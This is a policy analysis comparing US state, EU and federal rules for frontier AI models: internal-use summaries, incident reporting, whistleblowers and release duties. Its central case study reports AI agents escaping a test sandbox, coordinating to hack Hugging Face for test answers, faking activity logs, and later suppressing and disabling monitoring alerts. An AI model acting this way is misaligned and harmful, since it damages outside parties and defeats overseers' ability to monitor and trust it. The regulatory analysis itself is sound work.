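New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy both of California's topics on internal use, including the undefined term "extensively". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original New York bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law is no more specific about what counts as extensive internal use. The three laws differ more in how they handle the summaries and in whether companies must register.

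| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework must cover internal use | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to | As in New York |
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
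| Express power to share summaries with other government bodies | No | Yes | No |
| Company disclosure statement | None | From January 1, 2027, renewed every two years | From January 1, 2027, renewed every year |

In California, a developer can replace the three-month reporting schedule with another reasonable schedule, such as twice a year, by writing to the Office of Emergency Services. The statute gives the office no express power to refuse the new schedule. In New York and Illinois, state officials must agree to any change.

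The New York State Senate's text also lets the state's office share summaries with other government bodies, and directs it to consider sending them to the attorney general. Kwon and Casper treat California as similar, but California's provision on sharing mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. New York's office can also write regulations, and may consider adding new reporting requirements. It could probably define "extensively" by regulation, whereas in California the legislature or a court would probably have to define it.

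New York's law is geographically narrower because it applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. If Heron's maker trained and ran a research model elsewhere and blocked access from its New York office, the law might not cover that model. The EU AI Act may have a similar weakness if a company blocks access from its Dublin office.

From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will each require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Developing and operating a model don't depend on releasing it, so a company that uses its models only internally must file too. A developer must file again early if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes materially out of date. Developers also pay the cost of running each state's scheme.

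New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the companies that have filed. New York's penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, and the Illinois General Assembly's bill set the same amount. Failing to file for a full year would cost a company $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer, though other penalties could also apply.

Neither law explicitly requires the statement to list the models a company uses, but both require it to include any information that state officials request. Officials could arguably request a list of the frontier models the company uses internally, which would be far more useful to them than the address of every office.

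On a plain reading, Illinois requires developers to send it internal-use summaries a year before it requires a framework. In the Illinois General Assembly's final text, the framework duty begins on January 1, 2028. The subsection on internal-use summaries has no start date of its own, so it would take effect with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027. The gap may cause little trouble in practice, because a large developer that already assesses internal use under its California framework can summarise the same assessments for Illinois.

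### Has federal law displaced the state laws?

No federal law had displaced the three state laws by early December 2026. The Daily Herald reported that at the signing of the Illinois law in July, Governor Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

According to CSIS, the US government has said it wants a federal framework that overrides the state laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that some state laws may be challenged or preempted (overridden by federal law) under an executive order or the White House's policy framework. An executive order can't repeal a state statute on its own, so displacing these laws would normally take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

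Congress may not act soon. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress want strict AI rules, but that any bill must avoid or override a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. A less strict federal law that overrode state laws could avoid a veto if enough members supported it.

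Illinois's emergency agency must also designate federal rules that require equivalent incident reports and independent audits, and a developer that meets those rules counts as complying with the Illinois act to that extent. The corresponding clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting. If officials interpret the Illinois clause broadly, a developer might be able to stop sending internal-use summaries by complying with a federal rule that does not mention internal use.

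### The three gaps that Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper compared the texts of the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They looked for ways internal use could escape oversight. Their method can show what a company could avoid under a law's wording, but not how often companies avoid it.

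The paper dates from January 2026, before Hochul signed the New York amendments and Illinois passed its law. Its account of New York is still useful because the provisions it cites match the amended text, which legislators introduced on January 6, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The paper finds that every set of rules has unclear scope. The state laws are the most explicit about internal use, and their main ambiguity is what "extensively" means. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Its ban on deploying a model without complying would therefore not cover a model used only inside the company.

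Another gap is that the rules call for checks at fixed points, while internal systems change continuously. In one example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, even though no single change was big enough to count under the company's own criteria. One assessed model can also split into several versions that develop separately. And if internal models are only about two months ahead of public ones, as METR found, a company could start using a model internally and release it to customers between two quarterly summaries.

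More frequent reports wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a duty to report every round of fine-tuning would overwhelm officials with minor changes. Kwon and Casper suggest adding assessments when a model shows a particular ability or is used for a new high-stakes task, and keeping records of changes for inspectors to examine. They acknowledge that inspectors would need enough technical expertise to understand those records.

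The last gap Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators can't see which internal systems exist. Users, journalists and researchers may notice problems with a released model even if the company doesn't disclose them, but an internal model gets no such outside attention. Officials also can't demand documents about a model they've never heard of. Kwon and Casper say New York's disclosure statement identifies the companies involved, but not their systems. They also object that states receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to verify them. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should partly meet that objection.

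Kwon and Casper suggest making the scope clearer by basing duties on what a system does, such as work the company depends on or tasks that need access to sensitive infrastructure. A simpler alternative is to count inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs. In the example above, the coding agent and the unattended experiments involve the same number of model-hours, so a compute limit could cover both. The limit would probably miss a pilot in which 20 staff let Heron change the company's security systems. A test based on function would cover it, but officials would have to rely on the company's description of the pilot. A state could require a review when a model meets either test.

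### What officials have learned so far

The public has learned very little from the summaries California requires. Developers submit them through a confidential portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains what to submit but gives no figures on filings. A large developer reporting every three months since January 1, 2026 would have sent three summaries by early December.

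SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests and limits access to officials who need the information. California's first annual report on incident data is due by January 1, 2027, but it is only required to cover critical safety incidents. The later reports from New York and Illinois may also include other information that officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they could describe general patterns in internal use.

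An earlier version of SB 53 would have made risk assessments for internal models public. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced public disclosure of these assessments with confidential summaries. They explained in the final law that publishing such information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how Heron can evade monitoring might help an employee steal it. But the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) values mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Outsiders can read what a company promised about internal use in its framework, but they can't compare it with the confidential summaries.

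*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Verification is the much weaker part of this arrangement for internal use, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary. If Heron's maker reported that Heron's unattended experiments posed little risk, officials would have little to check that claim against unless an employee came forward or something went wrong.

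## How would a government learn of harm before release?

Officials can learn through two legal channels that something has gone wrong with an unreleased model. Developers must report certain incidents, and the law protects some employees who report dangers. Both channels apply only in limited circumstances. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests in July 2026, a California official concluded that the state's reporting duty didn't apply. Most of the public information about the break-in came from the two companies, outside researchers and California's attorney general.

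### What the state laws count as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation. In the Californian text that AGORA reproduces, the definition has four categories:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
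- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during evaluations designed to bring it out. If hackers copied Heron's weights the week after pretraining, Heron's maker wouldn't have to tell California unless someone died or was injured as a result.

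California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours to report an incident once their laws apply.

The Californian report can be very short. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Adding information later is optional. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could file a report, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports.

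### What the EU counts as an incident

Under the EU AI Act, a company whose model poses systemic risk must promptly report any serious incident to the AI Office. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| First report due within | Type of incident |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
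| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights |
| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |

A company that signed the Code must also report an incident when it has good reason to suspect that its model caused it. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports cover the chain of events and the root cause, so officials should learn much more from them than from California's form.

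The Code would require Heron's maker to report the stolen weights within five days, even if no one was hurt. But its list of reportable incidents may miss a case that the state laws can cover. If Heron faked its test results to hide a dangerous ability, and its maker found out before any damage occurred, California's deception category could apply, while nothing on the Code's list clearly fits.

### Who can report a concern

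California's whistleblower rules define an incident slightly more broadly than its reporting duty does. Under the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, theft of model weights counts as an incident if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt. The rules also refer to foundation models in general, so it matters less whether an unfinished Heron has passed 10^26 operations.

They protect only a small group of people, however. A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training tasks and notices that Heron has got out of its sandbox may not qualify.

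Covered employees can report a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports.

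The engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report violations of SB 53. But if an alarming incident falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident, the company can lawfully keep it to itself, and the engineer would have trouble pointing to a law the company had broken.

The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that their report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in a report.

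Illinois's whistleblower protections begin in January 2027. New York's general labour law already protects employees, former employees and some contractors who report a legal violation or a substantial danger to the public. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, former staff and contractors, and lets them report directly to the authorities.

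### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents, which ran mainly on OpenAI's unreleased research model, were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant them to work without internet access or contact with each other. They got around both limits and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

About 1,200 agents found the message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

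OpenAI had earlier warnings. The internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Constantin reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

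Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company says one of its own security alerts, on July 19, led investigators to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, the California Attorney General says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

If the deadlines had run from the company's discovery on July 20, they would have fallen on July 23 in New York (72 hours), July 25 under the Code (five days) and August 4 in California (15 days). OpenAI told the public before any of these dates. If the June 27 alert had counted as discovering a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have been July 12, a day after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, early enough for officials to ask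 questions before the attack.

The length of the deadline therefore matters less than when the company discovers the incident, which depends on how well it monitors its models. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they didn't run on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. SB 53 doesn't require such monitoring, so a developer that watches its tests less closely will discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

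### Why California said no report was due

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Three of the four categories clearly didn't apply, because nobody was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. It is harder to say whether the deception category applied, and Arnold and Llerena examine its conditions one by one.

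In July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers, but they might simply have been using every means available, and there was no public evidence on whether they had tried to hide this. Mission Local has since reported that METR and Redwood Research found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they were deceptive.

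The exclusion for evaluations in California's AI law was probably not an obstacle. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

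The condition least likely to have been met is that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, which they think falls far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

A reasonable official could have decided otherwise. SB 53 has a separate category for catastrophic harm that has already happened, so its deception category must be able to apply before a disaster. The law also lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could happen. Hundreds of agents coordinated such an attack for two and a half days and hid some of what they did, which is at least some evidence that the risk had grown.

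Snow also testified 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their detailed findings. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or increased the risk until someone has investigated it. Yet SB 53 requires the company to provide information only if those conditions are already met. The company, which has an obvious interest in the answer, is the first to judge whether they are met.

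The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is sensible, since an ordinary data theft at an AI company may have nothing to do with its models, but it's a weaker reason for exempting from reporting an attack that the models themselves carried out.

A later discovery may fit the deception category better. According to an OpenAI report from early October, described in Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), agents the company was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. That comes close to subverting a developer's monitoring, and it happened in internal use rather than in a test of hacking. People could still dispute whether it increased catastrophic risk enough to be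 reportable.

### Did the EU duty apply?

The break-in fits the Code's list much more easily, because the list includes serious cyberattacks whether or not anyone is hurt. The main doubt, as Constantin notes, is whether Europe's rules apply to the unreleased model that carried out most of the break-in.

If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by then, OpenAI probably had to report Sol's part in the incident anyway. According to OpenAI, agents running on Sol reproduced one of the attack methods and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI would have struggled to explain that without describing the whole attack, so its report would have revealed much of what the unreleased model did.

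Even if OpenAI had missed the Code's July deadline, the Commission could not have penalised it at the time, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August.

### How the facts came out

The first accounts were brief. According to Fortune (2026), executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail by July 24, and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on August 26, and METR and Redwood Research published their findings the same day.

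The outside investigation was independent but small. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to 13, according to beSpacific's repost of the opening of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They stated that, apart from redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their work is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether the company acted responsibly.

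State attorneys general could ask about that. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later announced that he had served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity risks.

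On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he calls unlawful. The two statutes on the complaint's front page concern unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither is specific to AI, and both can apply whether or not an incident meets SB 53's definition.

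A subpoena doesn't guarantee full answers either. Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has tested these claims yet. But a state that has to subpoena and then sue a company will learn about a dangerous model months later than one that receives a prompt report.

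### How often do such incidents happen?

One case isn't enough to answer that question, and this one became known partly by luck. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it. The same agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems, and if they had gone no further, there would have been no outside victim to announce it.

Other disclosures suggest that the case wasn't isolated. Mission Local reports that models at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not previously disclosed. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

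The figure of 80 comes from the state's side of a lawsuit and doesn't measure how serious the incidents were. An agent that reached a blocked web page and a group of agents that broke into another company might each count as one. This mix is also the best argument for a narrow definition, because a duty to report every failed sandbox could make the serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Still, a state office could probably read 80 reports as short as California's form allows.

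Companies may not know how many incidents they have had. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the monitoring system misses an escape, the developer doesn't learn of it and California's 15-day reporting period doesn't start.

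KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, xAI and several others had disclosed no similar events. They may have had none, or they may have chosen not to mention them. California's first annual incident report may not resolve this, since it could list no incidents whether there were no escapes or dozens that fell below the reporting threshold.

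## What must happen before a model is released?

More duties apply at release than at any other stage. In Europe, the maker of a model like Heron must finish a full risk assessment, judge the remaining risks acceptable, usually bring in outside evaluators, and report to the AI Office. In California it must publish a transparency report, and New York and Illinois have passed similar requirements. None of these laws requires the company to get a government's permission before release. In June 2026, however, the US government interrupted one company's sales and slowed another's release without a law requiring such permission.

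Release is also the easiest stage to regulate. It has a date, and officials have a more or less finished product to examine.

### The European steps

The Code of Practice sets out steps for models with systemic risk, starting with identifying the risks. According to METR, signatories must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Heron's maker then analyses each one. For cyberattacks, it might work out how a criminal gang would use Heron, test whether Heron can break into realistic networks, and estimate the likely damage.

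If the company judges the risk unacceptable under its own safety framework, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators for each new frontier model. METR lists what they may need to see, including the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and the company's standing instructions to it. Giving them the recommended twenty business days of access can hurt a company racing its rivals. But an evaluator who has Heron for three days can do little more than run ready-made tests, and would probably miss an ability that nobody expected.

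A company can skip the outside evaluators if it considers the new model "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of Heron, but a flagship should rarely qualify, because companies sell flagships as more capable than the last model. The Code also exempts a company that searched early and found no qualified evaluator, though the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

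Even a good outside evaluation can miss problems if the company keeps training Heron during those four weeks, because the evaluators would have tested a version that customers never use.

All this goes into the Model Report, where the developer describes Heron and what it can do, documents the assessment and the safeguards, and justifies the decision that the risks are acceptable. The developer sends the report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

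The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so Heron's maker could submit it and release Heron the same day, before any official had read it. The Commission can evaluate a model before release, as Stan notes, but officials would have to start that evaluation on their own initiative and without the report, the document that would help them most.

### The state transparency report

In California, the developer must publish its transparency report before or at the same time as the release. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, itemises the contents. Every frontier developer, even one below the revenue threshold, must give:

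- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages and types of output that the model supports;
- the intended uses and any restrictions on them.

A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in a model card, the technical document companies often publish with a new model. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

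| | EU Model Report | State transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | AI Office | The public |
| Risks it must address | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, and loss of control |
| Outside evaluators | Normally required | The company reports how far it used them, which may be not at all |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | Required | Not required |
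| Government approval | Not required | Not required |

Suppose tests show that Heron can help an amateur make a nerve agent, and its maker decides that screening users' prompts is a good enough safeguard. If the company's framework allows release with that safeguard, it can release Heron and comply with SB 53 by publishing a summary of the finding, even if most experts think the screening is weak. The company would violate SB 53 if it made a materially false statement about the danger, or if its framework ruled out the release. Other laws, such as those on negligence, might still apply if someone were hurt.

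The state laws therefore require disclosure but don't set a safety standard. The European rules come closer to setting one, because a company must judge the risk acceptable and the Commission can challenge that judgement. But they don't define how much help with making a nerve agent is too much. A drug company, by contrast, has to persuade a regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it.

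### The ban that New York dropped

The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing a crime with little human involvement.

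The amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the ban, and METR's comparison of the final Act with California's law lists no such ban. California's 2024 bill, which was vetoed, had contained a similar one. CSIS sees a wider pattern in which the strictest state proposals fail and those that resemble existing industry practice become law.

The ban would also have covered some uses of a model before its release. Gluck records that the bill defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as supplying it to others, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation. If Heron's maker had used a dangerous version for its own accounts or product code, the ban could have applied before any customer had access to it.

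Gluck calls the provision "strict liability", which doesn't seem right. Strict liability makes a company responsible however careful it was. This ban depended on whether the risk was unreasonable, much as negligence law does. Critics could fairly say that a developer can't know in advance what a court will find unreasonable, especially for a technology with so few precedents, but the same is true of many dangerous products. The ban would also have given the state an argument against a company whose own framework was lax.

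### How the Commission has used its powers

Until August 2, 2026, a company that skipped the European steps was breaking the law, but the Commission couldn't penalise it. The Commission began using its new powers with the information requests of August 24. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate models and reduce risk. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, didn't name the companies. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026),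 from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, puts the number of companies at more than thirty, but it is a weaker source.

On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. By late November, according to Uuk, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail:

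- how many safety incidents they had had;
- where these affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices;
- what they knew about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission's only publicly known steps have been to ask questions. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want it to also use evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Gathering evidence first is reasonable, but until the Commission challenges a release, companies won't know how much weight it gives to their own view of acceptable risk.

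### Testing by the US government

The US government tests some models before release, but only by agreement. Five developers have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. President Trump created a second arrangement on June 2 through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified process to measure their cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".

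The 30 days for government review come before the partners get the model. If the review took all 30 days and the partners then had two weeks of early access, the developer would wait about six weeks before a general release. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

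Officials went through the detailed framework with companies at the White House on August 4 but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in mid-October that the framework was still secret and that nobody outside could tell which models it covered. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. A range of officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which would reduce the problem of testing a version that customers never use.

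During the review, the framework reportedly limits employees' access to the model and requires detailed logs of who uses it. If these rules apply to the developer's own staff, they restrict internal use more firmly than anything in the state laws, though they are voluntary.

It isn't clear exactly which companies take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Later that month, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were participating. In September, six companies also signed a broader White House accord on voluntary safety practices, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

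### Can the US government delay a release?

The June order gives the government no power to delay a release. It expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" (official approval before release). According to the legal site Just Security, the president would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new law to create such a requirement, and the order doesn't invoke any existing statute.

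But ten days after the order, the government issued its export control directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, from the think tank Atlantic Council, describes the directive as an order to shut down Fable 5 and objects that the government can suspend a flagship product with little warning "under criteria the public has never seen".

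US officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let them approve access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Conner calls the result "de facto" licensing, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the framework is voluntary "in name only". Both descriptions have some merit, because a company that has just watched the government shut down a rival's model is unlikely to refuse a request. But a real licensing system would normally have published criteria and a right of appeal. Without published criteria, a developer that wanted to challenge the government's decision about its model would have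 trouble finding out what test it had failed.

Companies also choose to delay releases. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its latest frontier model for six weeks to develop stronger safeguards. Its chief executive said the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). No law required the delay, which is longer than the federal review allows.

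### What GPT-5.6 had to file

The release of GPT-5.6 shows how these duties fit together. OpenAI confirmed on June 26, 2026 that only a limited group of organisations would get the model at first, then released it publicly on July 9. The table assumes that GPT-5.6 is above both compute thresholds, as a flagship model presumably is.

| Document or step | Date | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement on limited access | Published June 26 | Anyone |
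| Government work with OpenAI on the release | Before July 9 | Results not public |
| California transparency report | Due when the first outside customer got access, and by July 9 at the latest | Anyone |
| EU Model Report | Normally due by the first supply to the EU market | AI Office |
| EU summary of training content | Due by the first supply to the EU market | Anyone |

In California, OpenAI's report was due immediately if the first customers used GPT-5.6 for ordinary work, because that counts as having "deployed" the model. If they were mainly evaluating it, the report was not due until July 9. The European dates depend on when the first customer in the EU got access. Outsiders can't check when OpenAI filed the Model Report because it is confidential. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

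AI agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, so a report due on July 9 couldn't have covered the break-in.

### Downloadable weights

If Heron's maker runs Heron on its own servers, it can block a dangerous user, add a safeguard overnight or switch the model off. Once it posts the weights for download, it can't do any of this to copies other people hold. The June directive could interrupt access to Fable because Anthropic controlled that access. A European recall of downloadable weights could stop their developer from distributing more copies and might make other websites remove theirs, but it couldn't remove copies from people's own computers.

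For a model with downloadable weights, such as Heron, the assessment before release is the company's last chance to keep a dangerous ability from spreading. Evaluators need to assume that someone will remove the safeguards and, a year later, connect the model to tools that don't exist yet. A safety margin that is adequate for a hosted model may be too small for one with downloadable weights.

The law treats downloadable and hosted models much the same. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so a downloadable Heron goes through the same steps as a hosted one, although under the Code its safeguards should suit the release method. In California, posting weights counts as deployment, and the developer must publish the same transparency report as for a chatbot.

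The federal framework, by contrast, excludes open models. According to Axios, it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. One argument for the exclusion is that independent researchers can examine downloadable weights without asking the company. Another is that federal limits on American models could help Chinese competitors, as RANE warns. If open models stay well behind the best closed ones, the government will also have already seen most of their abilities in closed models. But a model close to the frontier could still be dangerous, and the exclusion means that federal officials are least likely to test open models, even though nobody can reverse their release.

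A developer can reduce the risk by offering Heron through its own servers for several months, watching how people misuse it, and only then posting the weights. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model. A model that the company has already hosted for six months is arguably neither, so posting its weights may not require a second report to California. In Europe, the duty to keep the risk assessment current would probably cover the change to open weights.

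## When must an updated model be assessed again?

A company that signed the EU's Code of Practice must reassess a released model when it has good reason to think its earlier safety argument no longer holds. Even without such a reason, it must normally reassess its most capable models every six months. California, New York and Illinois instead require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version. Under both approaches, the company is the first to judge whether a change is big enough to trigger the requirement.

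### How a released model changes

After release, Heron's maker can train it further, connect it to new tools, give it more inference compute for each problem, rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions Heron receives before each conversation) or loosen a filter. Only further training changes Heron's weights, but any of these changes could make it more dangerous.

Such changes are common. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society examined 143 updates that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI made between October 2023 and January 2025. It judged that 61.1 percent of them could increase systemic risk, based on the kind of change, such as a new feature or a wider launch, rather than on observed harm. Only 4.8 percent focused on safety or security. Updated models were on average 10.2 percent more accurate on graduate-level questions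 than at their first release, and 32.3 percent more accurate on mathematical reasoning.

### The European test

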